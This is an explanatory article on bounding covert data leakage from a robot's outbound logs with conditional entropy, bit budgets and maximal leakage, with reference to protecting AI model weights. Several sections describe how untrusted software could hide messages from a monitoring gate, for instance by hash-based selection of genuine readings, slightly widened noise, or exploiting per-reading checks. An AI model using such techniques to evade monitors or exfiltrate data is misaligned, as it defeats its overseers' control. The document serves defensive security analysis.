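# Conditional entropy as a limit on hidden content in a robot's outbound data

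## What is measured: a robot's log, a trusted record and the unpredicted bits

In information theory, conditional entropy is the average number of bits someone still needs to specify one thing when they already know another. Security engineers can apply it to the data a robot sends to the outside world. The robot's operator knows a good deal about what that data should look like. The robot's software can't hide a message in the parts the operator can predict exactly, because any change would show. The size of the unpredicted part, in bits, might therefore limit the size of a message the software could smuggle out.

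Limits of this kind have a long history in computer security. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a covert channel as any channel through which a process can pass information against the system's security policy. The guideline belongs to the "Orange Book", the US Defense Department's criteria for judging secure computers. *The Rainbow Books* dates the criteria to August 1983 and their adoption as a Defense Department standard to December 1985. The guideline allows some covert channels to remain. It classes rates above 100 bits a second as "high", because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and treats rates below 1 bit a second as acceptable in most settings. The current US catalogue of security controls takes the same approach. Its entry on covert channels, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, calls for an estimate of their maximum bandwidth. A companion entry, which Tenable's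 *Maximum Bandwidth* gives in an older wording, requires the organisation to reduce that bandwidth to a value it chooses.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of the unpredicted part of a robot's log. The nearest measured cases are web traffic, virtual machines and servers that run language models, so most of the evidence has to come from them.

### The robot, the gate and the receiver

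The owners of a wheeled warehouse robot might keep it off open networks, but it would still send out a log, X, which covers everything that leaves the machine: sensor readings, computed outputs such as its estimated position, and messages.

Real robot logs can be small. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, captured ten minutes of traffic from the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. Every 300 seconds the G1 sent outside servers 4.5 to 4.6 kilobytes of structured text containing battery voltages and temperatures, the orientation of the body, the torque and temperature of every joint, a list of active services, and figures for processor load and memory. This is about 120 bits a second, or 1.3 megabytes a day. The same brief, whose lead author works for a robot-security company, also gives rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits a second for the two connections.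 The reports are too small to produce those rates, so the payload size is the more reliable figure. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a longer report on the same machine, describes the connections as persistent and made without notice to the user.

The defender does not trust the robot's software, because an intruder may have altered it or it may have arrived already compromised. The defender does trust a separate body of data, the trusted record Y: readings from sensors that the software cannot alter, commands that operators issued, and the results of deterministic replay, which means rerunning the same program on recorded inputs, which should give the same outputs. A gate between the robot and the outside world holds each stretch of log and checks it against Y to determine what to release.

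*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gate for an AI data centre. It draws on the "active warden", a device that intercepts traffic, rewrites the fields that the sender could have filled at will, and then sends the traffic on. The gateway cleans packet headers and evens out timing. It does not change unverifiable values inside the data itself, such as processor temperatures, and the design relies on rules to limit how much of that data may go out. A robot's log consists mostly of such values, so the robot is a harder case than the data centre.

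The gate also has to read the log before it is encrypted, because the G1 encrypts its reports and encrypted data is entirely unpredictable to anyone without the key. Giving the gate the key would not fully solve this problem. Cankaya and colleagues note that a sender who can freely choose encryption keys could use that choice to carry a message.

The receiver gets whatever the gate releases. Crandall, Brevik and colleagues, in *Putting Trojans on the Horns of a Dilemma*, describe this kind of theft as ordinary communication in which the malicious program is the encoder, the outsider is the decoder, and the visible output is the channel between them. Their example is a Trojan on a cash machine that leaks a 53-bit card number. On the robot, the hidden message, M, might be a password or a map of the building. The defender has to assume that the receiver knows the hiding scheme, since the encoder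 and decoder could have shared it beforehand. The scheme can be very simple. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the textbook example of hiding a message in the lowest bit of each pixel of an image. The image looks the same, but anyone who knows the rule can read the message. The lowest bit of a joint temperature would work just as well.

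### Why count bits instead of searching for secrets

A robot's log can be searched for things that should not be in it, just as companies use data-loss prevention software to scan outgoing traffic for card numbers or excerpts from confidential documents. Borders and Prakash's *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* points out that such scanning stops careless leaks but fails against encrypted ones. Well-encrypted text looks like random digits, as do the last digits of most sensor readings, so the search has nothing recognisable to find.

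More sophisticated filters help only a little. Rinberg and colleagues discuss two for language-model output. One flags odd surface patterns, such as long strings of numbers, and an attacker can evade it by turning the numbers into words. The other uses a language model to flag text that is improbable as a whole, and an attacker can evade it by encoding the message in choices among fairly probable words. A range check on a robot's temperature readings has the same weakness. It passes every temperature in the normal range, so an attacker can encode a message in the choice of which normal temperatures to report.

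Borders and Prakash therefore set out to measure and limit the volume that could leave, instead of trying to detect the secret. For a web browser, they predicted each request's contents from the earlier requests, the pages that servers had sent back and the rules of the protocol, and counted only the departures from that prediction. Clicking one of n links on a page counts as log2(n) bits, however long the link's address, so a choice among 32 links counts as 5 bits. Over six half-hour browsing sessions, the count was between 0.3% and 6% of the raw bytes. In the social-networking session, 1.4 megabytes of requests counted as about 15 kilobytes.

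The great merit of that count is that it does not depend on how the attacker hides the message. However, it leaves out timing. A program can signal by choosing when to send an innocent request, and Borders and Prakash put off measuring that. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, describes other channels of this kind: the length of an output, the decision to send anything at all, and the choice among equally legitimate phrasings. It concludes that designers cannot remove such channels completely and should aim to leave only low-bandwidth ones that they can model and monitor. For the robot, the simplest course is to send a log of fixed size at fixed times. Any remaining freedom in timing or length counts as part of X.

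AI developers have begun to limit volume too, because the numerical weights of a large model take up a lot of space. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on the rate at which data may leave the systems that hold its model weights. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* considers a company that sends out a terabyte of text a day and wants to protect a one-terabyte model. A cap alone would delay the theft by about a day. If the company first compresses its legitimate text using a language model's predictions, it can lower the cap and extend the delay to five to ten days, by the post's rough figures.

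*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes limits on the amount of communication from methods that capture the content and rerun the workload to check it. Counting unpredicted bits combines the two, since the defender predicts as much of the content as possible and applies the limit only to the rest.

### Entropy and its relatives

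A small example will serve for all the definitions. At every junction the robot logs whether it turned left or right.

**Entropy** is the average number of bits needed to specify the log with no other knowledge. If p(x) is the probability of log x,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

where Σ means a sum over all possible logs. If left and right are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit a turn. If the robot turns left 99 times in 100, it drops to 0.08 bits, because a reader who guesses "left" is nearly always right.

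**Conditional entropy** is what remains when the reader also has the trusted record:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log2 p(x|y)

Suppose the robot turns left and right equally often, and the trusted record Y contains the operator's commands, which the robot follows 99 times in 100. Encoding each turn takes 1 bit without Y, but only about 0.08 bits on average with it. The residual is the part of the log that Y does not predict.

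**Mutual information** is the difference between the two, the amount that one quantity reveals about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), here 0.92 bits a turn. The version that matters for smuggling concerns the message, with the trusted record already taken into account:

I(M;X|Y) = H(X|Y) − H(X|M,Y) ≤ H(X|Y)

The inequality holds because the entropy of a digital log is never negative. Suppose the lowest bit of some reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given Y. The software can replace it with one bit of M, and the receiver learns exactly 1 bit. If Y determines that bit and a gate requires the log to agree with Y, the receiver learns nothing from it.

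This limit holds under two conditions. The trusted record must not contain any of M, and H(X|Y) must be calculated for the log the robot actually sends, whether or not that log is honest. Software that starts sending random numbers raises H(X|Y), so a value measured earlier on honest logs does not limit how much it can hide.

The gate does not know the true probabilities in any case. It has a predictor, q, a model that gives each possible log a probability given the trusted record. The **code length** of a log is

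L(x|y) = −log2 q(x|y)

If q gave a log probability 1/8, the log's code length is 3 bits. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, can store a log in very nearly as many bits as its code length, and as *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* explains, better probability estimates mean fewer bits. Because code length is defined for a single log, the gate can compute it when the log arrives, whereas entropy is an average over everything the robot might have sent.

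**Cross-entropy** is the average code length when the data follow p and the predictor uses q:

−Σ p(x,y) log2 q(x|y) ≥ H(X|Y)

The two sides are equal only when q is right. If the robot obeys 99% of commands and the predictor assumes 90%, the average code length is 0.18 bits a turn, against a true conditional entropy of 0.08. The extra 0.10 comes from misspecification, the difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. So on honest data, a poor predictor makes the residual look too big on average.

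### Sensor readings and computed outputs

A robot, in Mayoral-Vilches's description, is a network in which sensors pass data to computers and on to actuators. Its log mixes material from different points along that path, so it helps to separate the sensor readings, S, from the computed outputs, C. The chain rule of entropy allows this without any loss:

H(S,C|Y) = H(S|Y) + H(C|S,Y)

The rule holds because the probability of seeing both s and c is the probability of s times the probability of c given s, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Suppose a wheel-speed reading has 3 unpredicted bits, and the robot also logs a 16-bit distance that a known program computes from the speed. If replay reproduces the distance exactly, the second term is zero and the pair has 3 unpredicted bits rather than 19.

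Trusted sensors reduce the first term but cannot bring it to zero, because every sensor has a noise floor, which is random noise that no predictor can remove. In a camera, this noise is present in every pixel. Replay reduces the second term, and in favourable cases the reduction is large. With replay on one language-model server, Rinberg and colleagues brought the share of the output that an attacker could exploit below 0.5%.

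But replay doesn't help with the first term, because if the software falsifies a wheel speed and then correctly computes the distance from it, the replay will match perfectly.

Recorded inputs can also hide a leak. Crandall and colleagues use the conditional entropy of the visible output given the random events in the hardware. In practice they can record only the events that reach the processor, and these may carry the secret too. A Trojan could request nearby data from the disk when a secret bit is 0 and distant data when it is 1. The recorded delay then contains the bit, and because the replay repeats the delay, the measurement misses the leak. A recorded input therefore belongs in Y only if the robot's software could not have influenced it. Otherwise the defender should count it with S.

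### A wheel-speed sensor in numbers

Suppose the robot reports the speed of one wheel 100 times a second as a 12-bit number, a count from 0 to 4,095. The raw rate is 1,200 bits a second, or 13 megabytes a day. A trusted sensor on the same wheel predicts each reading with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) error with a standard deviation, σ, of 2 counts, so about two readings in three fall within 2 counts of the prediction.

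For an error of e counts, the Gaussian formula gives a code length of

log2(σ√(2π)) + (e²/2σ²) log2(e₀)

where e₀ is the constant 2.718. The average of e²/σ² is 1, so the average code length is log2(σ) + ½ log2(2π) + ½ log2(e₀). The last two terms come to 1.33 and 0.72, or 2.05 together, whatever the sensor. With σ = 2 the residual is

log2(2) + 2.05 = 3.05 bits a reading

The formula is strictly for a continuous quantity, but with a spread of 2 counts, rounding to whole numbers changes the result by less than 0.02 bits. For the gate, each reading is about as unpredictable as a choice among eight equally likely values. At 100 readings a second, the entropy comes to 305 bits a second, or 3.3 megabytes a day, which is a quarter of the raw log.

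The code length of a single reading varies around the average and rises quickly with the reading's distance from the prediction. A reading that matches the prediction exactly takes 2.3 bits, one 6 counts off takes 8.8, and one 20 counts off takes about 74. Improving the trusted sensor has a much smaller effect, since halving the error from 2 counts to 1 removes only about 1 bit a reading. The calculation treats each error as independent of the one before. If errors drift slowly, as they might with a worn tyre, a good predictor can use the last error to estimate the next, and the true residual is lower than calculated.

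The 305 bits a second from one wheel is three times the rate the Orange Book counts as "high". The G1's reports, including all joint and battery data, came to less than half the wheel's rate, even before the defender predicted any of it. How often a robot reports can therefore matter as much as how well the defender predicts.

How bad that is depends on the size of the secret. If every unpredicted bit carried part of the message, a 53-bit card number would leak in under a fifth of a second. A 100-megabyte file, the size *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* uses as typical for a small private add-on to a language model, would take a month. A one-terabyte model would take more than 800 years.

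Whether 305 bits a second is a limit depends on what the gate does with it, and there are three views. The first is that software that has to stay undetected must send logs that look statistically like honest ones, so the average residual of honest logs limits what it can hide. The second is that the gate should not rely on the average but restrict the accepted set, which is all the logs it would let through for a given trusted record. It could do this with a bit budget, a maximum total code length per period. The third is that the gate should throw the residual away and send out a coarser log or one rebuilt from the trusted record.

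## First view: the average residual limits what can be hidden without detection

On the first view, the defender needs one number, the average unpredicted bits per reading, and can measure it before the robot starts work. An honest wheel-speed log has 3.05 unpredicted bits a reading, or 305 bits a second. On this view, software can't send a message through the wheel readings much faster than that without being detected, whatever code it shares with the receiver. The argument is that the conditional entropy of a log limits how much information a message inside it can carry, which takes only a few lines to prove, and that software can't raise that entropy by much without changing the log in ways a gate could detect.

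### The proof

We want to limit I(M;X), the information about the message that the receiver can get from the log. If the message is k random bits and the receiver recovers them all, I(M;X) equals k, so limiting I(M;X) also limits how long such a message can be. Engineers also use mutual information to rate ordinary communication channels. In *Covert channel detection using Information Theory*, Hélouët and Roumy (2011) define a channel's capacity as the largest average mutual information per use. They point out that capacity can be less than one bit, so a leak of one bit in every hundred readings still counts.

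The proof assumes that M is independent of Y, which means that the trusted record on its own tells nobody anything about the message.

Start by giving the receiver the trusted record as well as the log. Extra data can't reduce what the receiver is able to learn:

I(M;X) ≤ I(M;X,Y)

The right-hand side splits into what Y reveals alone and what X adds to it:

I(M;X,Y) = I(M;Y) + I(M;X|Y)

Independence makes I(M;Y) zero, which leaves I(M;X|Y). This can't exceed H(X|Y), because it equals H(X|Y) minus H(X|M,Y), which is never negative. Therefore

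I(M;X) ≤ I(M;X|Y) ≤ H(X|Y)

The limit holds however the software encodes the message and however much computing power the receiver has. Because the first step assumes the receiver has Y, the limit holds even against someone who has stolen a copy of the trusted record. It also holds if the software and the receiver share a secret key K, provided M is independent of Y and K together. By the same steps, the receiver then learns at most H(X|Y,K) bits, which is no more than H(X|Y).

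Allowing occasional errors lets the message be only slightly longer. Fano's inequality limits the message to at most (H(X|Y) + 1)/0.99 bits if the receiver recovers all of it 99% of the time. For a long message, that is about 1% above the error-free limit of H(X|Y) bits.

The independence assumption matters more. Suppose the secret is the operator's commands to the robot that logs its left and right turns. The commands are part of Y, so H(X|Y) is only 0.08 bits per turn, yet anyone who reads an honest log learns 0.92 bits about the commands per turn. H(X|Y) limits what the software can add to the log, but it doesn't protect secrets already in the trusted record, including any that got into the recording used for replay.

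### Honest logs and the logs the robot sends

The proof concerns the log that leaves the robot, but the defender has measured honest logs, denoted X₀. For the wheel, H(X₀|Y) is 3.05 bits a reading, but software that filled all 12 bits of each reading with encrypted data could send 1,200 bits a second.

Software that replaced the readings with random 12-bit numbers would soon be detected. Honest readings fall within 6 counts of the trusted sensor's prediction more than 99% of the time, while random numbers usually miss it by hundreds or thousands. The first view generalises from this that the more entropy the software adds, the less the log resembles an honest one.

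The cryptographer Christian Cachin gave the idea an exact form in his model of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, explain the setting with an older puzzle in which a warden lets two prisoners write to each other but will punish them if he finds a hidden message in a letter. Under Cachin's definition, the hiding is perfect if letters with hidden messages have exactly the same probability distribution as ordinary letters. The warden then can't do better than guess, however many letters he collects and whatever statistical test he uses.

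On the robot the gate plays the warden, and it holds the trusted record as well as the log. Perfect hiding therefore requires the pair (X,Y) to have the same joint distribution as the honest pair (X₀,Y). Conditional entropy depends on that joint distribution and nothing else, so H(X|Y) equals H(X₀|Y), and the proof becomes

I(M;X) ≤ H(X₀|Y)

The defender can estimate the right-hand side from honest logs, which is what the first view promised.

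Wang and Moulin describe a simple method of perfect hiding that goes back to Cachin. Sender and receiver agree on a hash function, a rule that turns any text into a short string of bits. The sender looks through ordinary texts until one has a hash equal to the message, and sends that text unaltered. A robot could do something similar if its wheel sensor took 1,000 readings a second and its log included only 100 of them. For each log entry, the software could choose from ten genuine readings and report, unaltered, the first one whose hash matched the next bit of an encrypted message. All ten would fail to match only about once in a thousand entries. If the ten readings are equally good samples of the same speed, and the hash splits honest readings evenly, the software would leak about 100 bits a second, a third of the limit.

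The method becomes impractical when one choice must carry many bits, because 20 bits would take about a million candidates. More efficient codes exist, and *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) shows that under Cachin's definition the achievable rate can get arbitrarily close to the entropy of the honest source.

Perfect hiding requires matching the joint distribution of the whole sequence of readings, not just the distribution of each reading. If a worn tyre makes the wheel's errors drift slowly, software that replaces them with independent errors of the right size will match each reading's distribution but lose the correlation between successive readings. Wang and Moulin call matching the distribution of individual readings order-1 security. For independent samples, they make a code with this property perfectly secure by shuffling the positions according to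 a secret key. Drifting errors are not independent, so this construction would not hide a message in them. The better the defender understands such regularities, the more detailed a model the software needs to imitate them.

### Hiding that is almost perfect

Real software would probably get the distribution slightly wrong, and a gate with limited data might not detect the error. So the first view also needs a limit on how much the entropy can change when the distribution changes slightly.

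Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, prove one for conditional entropy, which information theorists also call equivocation. They measure the difference between two distributions by total variation distance, d. This is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes, and it equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If d is 0.01, no test can raise the alarm on dishonest data more than one percentage point more often than on honest data. For a log entry with n possible values,

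|H(X|Y) − H(X₀|Y)| ≤ d log2(n − 1) + h(d)

where h(d) = −d log2 d − (1 − d) log2(1 − d), the entropy of an event with probability d. The distance is between the joint distributions of log and trusted record.

A 12-bit reading has 4,096 possible values. With d = 0.01, the first term is 0.12 bits and the second is 0.08, so the conditional entropy can differ by up to about 0.20 bits. The wheel's limit rises from 3.05 to at most 3.25 bits a reading, or 325 bits a second. The formula doesn't include the size of the trusted record, so the bound is no looser when Y contains hours of video.

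Alhejji and Smith also show that no tighter bound holds in general. In the worst case, the trusted record predicts a value completely, but the software replaces that value with a random one 1% of the time. For the wheel, which is already noisy, the same replacement would add about 0.17 bits.

Those figures are for a single reading, and even a negligible distance per reading adds up over a long log. If the software replaced 1% of the wheel readings at random, the gate would see about one wild value every second. The defender should therefore apply the bound to everything the gate can compare, such as an hour of log. An hour holds 360,000 readings, or 4.32 million raw bits. If its distance from an honest hour is 0.01, the entropy can rise by about 43,200 bits, only 4% of the honest residual of 1.1 million bits. But this average includes a 1% chance of an hour filled entirely with message, which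 the second view is meant to handle.

Cachin measured near-perfect hiding by relative entropy instead:

D = Σ p log2(p/s)

Here p is the probability of a log from honest software and s its probability from software that hides messages. The average of 0.10 bits that a wrong predictor added to the code length of each robot turn was a relative entropy. Pinsker's inequality implies that if the relative entropy D is below about 0.0003 bits, the total variation distance is at most 0.01, and the continuity bound applies.

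The relative entropy D also limits the gate directly. A gate that never raises a false alarm must miss the hidden messages with probability at least 2^−D. If D is 1 bit for the whole log, the gate misses them at least half the time.

For long sequences, Cachin proposed a looser standard, which counts hiding as perfect if D divided by the length of the log tends to zero. Wang and Moulin object that D itself can still grow without limit, in which case the warden's chance of error falls to zero and the word "perfect" is misleading. This favours the defender, because a gate that keeps its records can use a month of data to detect hiding that it would miss in a minute of data.

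The constraint is tight for the wheel. Suppose the software makes its errors 1% wider than honest ones, so the standard deviation is 2.02 counts instead of 2. Each reading gains 0.014 bits of entropy, and the relative entropy is only 0.00014 bits a reading. Over an hour, the gain is about 5,200 bits, half a percent of the honest residual. But D reaches 51 bits, and even a gate that only averaged the squared errors would almost certainly detect the change. To keep D to 1 bit for the hour, the software could widen the errors by only 0.14%, which would gain about 720 bits.

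Halving the change in width halves the gain but cuts D to a quarter, so the number of extra bits the software can safely add grows only with the square root of the log's length. Over four hours, it can add about 1,440 bits, while the honest residual is 4.4 million bits. So if the sender has to escape notice and the gate uses its data well, the limit on hidden content is only slightly above the honest residual.

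### Measuring the suspect software itself

Crandall and colleagues close the gap in another way. They measure the suspect software itself, including any Trojan, so they don't need a set of honest logs. They save the state of the computer before a transaction, record the unpredictable hardware events while it runs, and then replay the transaction many times with those events fixed and a different secret each time. They count the distinct outputs to work out how much information about the secret the output could carry. If the output never changes, it carries none.

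In their notation, A is the secret, B is the visible output and N stands for the random hardware events. With N fixed, only the secret can make the output vary, and they conclude that

I(B;A) = H(B|N)

This is the limit from the proof, with the secret in place of M, the output in place of X and the hardware events in place of Y. In general, the equals sign should be ≤. For example, if the secret is one bit and the software reverses it whenever a random hardware bit is 1, an outsider who sees only the output learns nothing about the secret, although H(B|N) is 1 bit. Equality holds for an outsider who also knows the hardware events. The error doesn't harm the defender, because H(B|N) is never less than the leak as long as N is independent of the secret.

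Crandall and colleagues tried the method on a complete Linux system in a virtual machine. The secret was a random string of ten letters, which an application encrypted, and the output was a checksum of all the hard-drive blocks that had changed. The policy allowed 2 bits of the secret to reach the disk. With no leak, ten replays with ten different secrets all gave the same checksum. When the program copied two bits of the secret to the disk, 38 replays gave only four different checksums, which the researchers count as 99.8% confidence that the program had kept to the policy. When it copied three bits, a fifth checksum appeared after only 5 replays. That was somewhat lucky, because seeing five of eight equally likely outputs takes about seven replays on average.

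The number of replays depends on how much leakage the policy allows. Confirming with 99.9% confidence that nothing leaks takes 11 replays, because a one-bit leak has two equally likely outputs and each replay after the first has an even chance of showing the other one. A policy that allows 2 bits takes 39 replays, and one that allows 5 bits takes 338. Crandall and colleagues did not measure running times, but the replays are independent and can run in parallel.

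Counting outputs treats them all as equally likely, which a Trojan can exploit. It could produce the same harmless output for 99% of card numbers and print the full number for the other 1%. Eleven replays with random card numbers would probably miss the 1%. Crandall and colleagues therefore add an allowance, δ, to the leak that the policy permits. They assume the attacker requires a certain chance of passing the test, say 90%. To pass 11 replays that often, the Trojan must give the harmless output for at least 99.04% of card numbers. The other 0.96% can each reveal 53 bits, so the average extra leak is 0.0096 × 53, or about 0.51 bits.

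This matches the value in their table, though their printed formula for δ gives only 0.12. A direct calculation of the entropy in this example gives 0.52, which is much closer to the table's value than to the formula's. For a 2-bit policy with 39 replays, the allowance drops to 0.14 bits because the attacker has to survive more replays.

On a robot, the method suits computed outputs. The defender could replay the calculation of distance from wheel speed with different passwords in memory, and any change in the result would expose a leak. The method is impractical for raw sensor noise, because one second of wheel readings has about 2^305 plausible versions, too many to count. It would also be hard to apply when the robot has a legitimate use for the secret. If the secret is the map of the building, a different map produces a different route, for which the defender has no recorded sensor readings.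 Crandall and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty for a computer whose secret is the name of the file it opens, and leave it to future work.

### A sender who accepts some risk of detection

Every version of the first view assumes that the sender wants to stay hidden. Crandall and colleagues represent this as a 90% chance of passing undetected. An attacker with that chance is eventually caught over repeated transactions, and the total leak, averaged over cases, stays near 5.1 bits under a policy that allows no leak. If the attacker accepts a lower chance, the Trojan can print more card numbers in full, and the limit on the leak rises.

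Harmsen and Pearlman build this choice into their definition of capacity, which is how fast a sender can communicate while keeping the probability of detection below a chosen level. This capacity depends on the detector as much as on the noise in the channel. Cachin's warden can run every conceivable test, but a real gate runs only a few, and the software only has to pass those. Harmsen and Pearlman note that practical detectors usually examine one image at a time and ignore the sequence. If a gate checked each wheel reading separately and passed anything within 6 counts of the prediction, the software could use all 13 permitted values equally often. Each reading could then carry 3.7 bits instead of 3.05, with no risk of detection by that gate.

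Someone who wants a single password may not mind if the operator discovers the theft a minute later. Such a sender is limited by how much of the log the gate releases before it reacts, not by the honest residual. For the wheel log, this is up to 1,200 bits per second of delay, enough for 22 card numbers.

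## Second view: limit the outputs that are accepted, not the average

Suppose a robot sends one log a minute, and the trusted record completely predicts 99 logs in every 100. The other one is an error dump, 1,000 random bits that neither replay nor the trusted sensors can reproduce. The conditional entropy of a log is then

h(0.01) + 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.08 + 10 = 10.1 bits

The 0.08 is the uncertainty about whether the log is a dump, and the 10 is the uncertainty about what a dump contains. Software with a 1,000-bit secret could encrypt it and send it as an error dump. The gate would accept the dump because honest robots send them too. That single log would carry a hundred times the first view's limit of about 10 bits, which is an average over logs.

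The second view puts the limit on the accepted set, the logs that the gate would let through for a given trusted record, because someone protecting a 53-bit card number needs to know how much information can leak in the next log. The average correctly gives the long-run leak, about 10 bits a log, if the software sends dumps only as often as honest software does.

### The counting lemma

A gate can enforce this limit with a bit budget. It uses a predictor q and a trusted record y to compute the code length of each log x, −log2 q(x|y), and accepts the log only if that length is at most L bits. This limits the output because, for any q and any fixed y, at most 2^L logs can pass.

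This is true because a log with a code length of at most L has a probability q(x|y) of at least 2^−L. If there are N such logs, their probabilities add up to at least N × 2^−L. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so N is at most 2^L. With a budget of 10 bits, for example, every accepted log has a probability of at least 1/1,024, so there can be at most 1,024 of them.

A receiver who gets one of at most 2^L logs can tell apart at most 2^L messages, so a message that always arrives intact has at most L bits. Allowing some errors lets the sender convey very little more. If the message is k random bits, each accepted log leads the receiver to one guess, so the chance of a correct guess is at most 2^(L−k). Under a 40-bit budget, a receiver who tries to learn a 53-bit card number from one log has at most a 1 in 8,192 chance of success.

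The proof requires no assumptions about honest logs or about whether the sender minds getting caught. An entropy computed from an assumed noise level is only as accurate as that assumption, but the lemma holds for any q. The lemma still requires the trusted record y to be independent of the message. If software could alter y, it could choose between accepted sets, and that choice would carry information.

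In the error-dump example, an ordinary log has a code length of 0.01 bits and a dump has a code length of 1,007 bits. A gate with a 100-bit budget would release every ordinary log and hold every dump for the operator to inspect. To release dumps automatically, the gate would need a budget of at least 1,007 bits, which is close to the number of bits one dump can carry.

If the receiver can see that the gate has blocked a log, "blocked" counts as one more possible output. This hardly matters with a large budget, but with a budget of zero bits it doubles the number of outputs from one to two. Software that can provoke a refusal could then send 1 bit per period.

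q must also consist of actual probabilities that add up to at most 1. The Gaussian formula used for the wheel gives a density, which happens to be safe when the standard deviation is 2 counts. At 0.2 counts, the density at the predicted value is about 2, so the formula gives a code length of −1 bit. A gate that used it would subtract a bit from the total for every reading that matched the prediction, and software could then hide extra bits in other readings without exceeding the limit.

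### Choosing the predictor

A poor predictor gives honest logs longer codes. Suppose the wheel sensor occasionally glitches and reports a speed 1,000 counts off. The Gaussian predictor gives this reading a code length of about 180,000 bits, a sixth of the total for an hour of honest readings. The limit still holds, but if the hour's budget is only slightly above the honest average, a single glitch would push the total over it and the gate would block an honest robot.

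A better predictor would give 99.9% of its weight to the Gaussian and spread the other 0.1% evenly over all 4,096 possible readings. A glitch would then take 22 bits to encode, and the ordinary readings would take only about 520 more bits an hour in total.

The predictor may also learn from earlier logs. For two logs in a row,

q(x₁,x₂|y) = q(x₁|y) q(x₂|x₁,y)

For any x₁, the second factor sums to at most 1 over all possible x₂, so the product sums to at most 1 over all pairs. The lemma therefore applies to pairs and, by the same argument, to sequences of any length. Software can try to train the predictor by sending odd readings until the predictor assigns them high probability. But the first odd readings add a lot to the total for the period, which still can't exceed L.

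If the gate chooses q after seeing the log, it has to count that choice in the code length. Otherwise, it could pick a predictor that gives the log it has just received a probability of 1. Every log would then have a code length of zero, and the budget would limit nothing. If the gate keeps the best of m predictors that it fixed beforehand, each admits at most 2^L logs, so together they admit at most m × 2^L. To keep the total within 2^L, the gate has to add log2(m) bits to the code length. Trying 1,024 noise levels and keeping the one that fits best adds 10 bits, which is negligible for an hour of data but not for a single reading.

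By the same reasoning, the gate can release readings one at a time instead of holding a whole hour of log. It keeps a running total and stops when the next reading would push that total over the budget. The software can influence when the gate stops, so the stopping point can also carry information, adding at most 19 bits for an hour of 360,000 readings.

### Channel capacity and maximal leakage

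For a given trusted record, the gate makes the path from software to receiver a noiseless channel: the software can send any accepted log, and the receiver gets exactly that log. Its capacity in bits is log2 of the number of accepted logs. This limit holds however the sender behaves, whereas the first view assumes that the sender behaves almost like honest software.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this noiseless limit to scripts that AI agents run. A script's programming language fixes the output for each input, so the limit is log2 of the number of outputs the script can produce. For the language model that directs the agent, the paper proposes a checkpoint on outgoing messages and counts the messages that can pass it. Fixed processing after the checkpoint can't increase the information. A robot's gate likewise limits the output of software that the defender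 can't analyse.

Capacity describes reliable communication, but an attacker may be satisfied with a better chance of guessing a password. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define maximal leakage to measure this improvement. For everything about the secret that an attacker might want to guess, they divide the chance of a correct guess after seeing the output by the chance before seeing it. Maximal leakage is log2 of the largest ratio, so a leak of ℓ bits makes no guess more than 2^ℓ times as likely to succeed. If an attacker had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a password, a 10-bit leak would raise it to about one in a thousand at most.

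Issa and colleagues show that maximal leakage has a simple formula, equal to a quantity known as Sibson mutual information of order infinity. For the hidden message and the log, with the trusted record fixed at y, it is

log2 Σ max p(x|m,y)

where the sum runs over the possible logs, and the maximum is over the messages m. No probability exceeds 1, so the sum can't exceed the number of accepted logs. A budget of L bits therefore limits the maximal leakage to L bits as well. Issa and colleagues prove that the measure stays the same if the attacker chooses what to guess after seeing the output, accepts an approximate answer or makes several guesses.

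Mutual information is never larger than maximal leakage and can be far smaller. Issa and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. One system reveals a whole 64-bit secret if the secret is a multiple of 8, and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. A second system always reveals the first 9 bits. The first system is slightly safer as measured by mutual information, at 8.2 bits compared with 9, but an attacker can guess the whole secret from it at least one time in eight, compared with once in 2^55 for the second.

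The error dump has the same structure. If the software sends dumps at the honest rate of 1% and fills each with a 1,000-bit secret, the mutual information is 10 bits per log. But one log gives the receiver a 1% chance of learning all 1,000 bits, and the maximal leakage is 993 bits.

### An hour of wheel readings

The two views give nearly the same figure for the wheel-speed sensor over an hour. An hour has 360,000 readings with an average code length of 3.05 bits, or 1.10 megabits in total. The code length of one reading has a standard deviation of 1.02 bits. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of readings, so for the hour it is 1.02 × 600, or 612 bits.

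A margin of six standard deviations sets the budget about 3,700 bits above the average, an increase of 0.3%. An honest robot would exceed this budget about once in a billion hours. The lemma is also nearly exact here, since the number of accepted logs, calculated from the volume of a sphere in 360,000 dimensions, corresponds to about 36 bits less than the budget.

This simple gate would also block about 99 in 100 hours of output from software that widened its errors by 1%. The wider errors would add about 5,200 bits an hour, which is more than the margin allows.

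The limit is reliable, but it isn't small. A robot with this budget could still send out more than 20,000 card numbers an hour.

The margin is a larger share of the total over shorter periods. For one second of readings, six standard deviations come to 61 bits on an average of 305, or 20%. A defender who worries about a single password might prefer one-second budgets anyway, because an hourly budget doesn't limit how much of the hour's content can leave in any one minute.

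Rare logs that use a lot of the budget have a much larger effect. With the error dump, 100 logs contain one dump on average, but a margin of six standard deviations has to allow for about seven, so the budget is about seven times the average. For a million logs, which would take almost two years at one a minute, the margin is still 6%.

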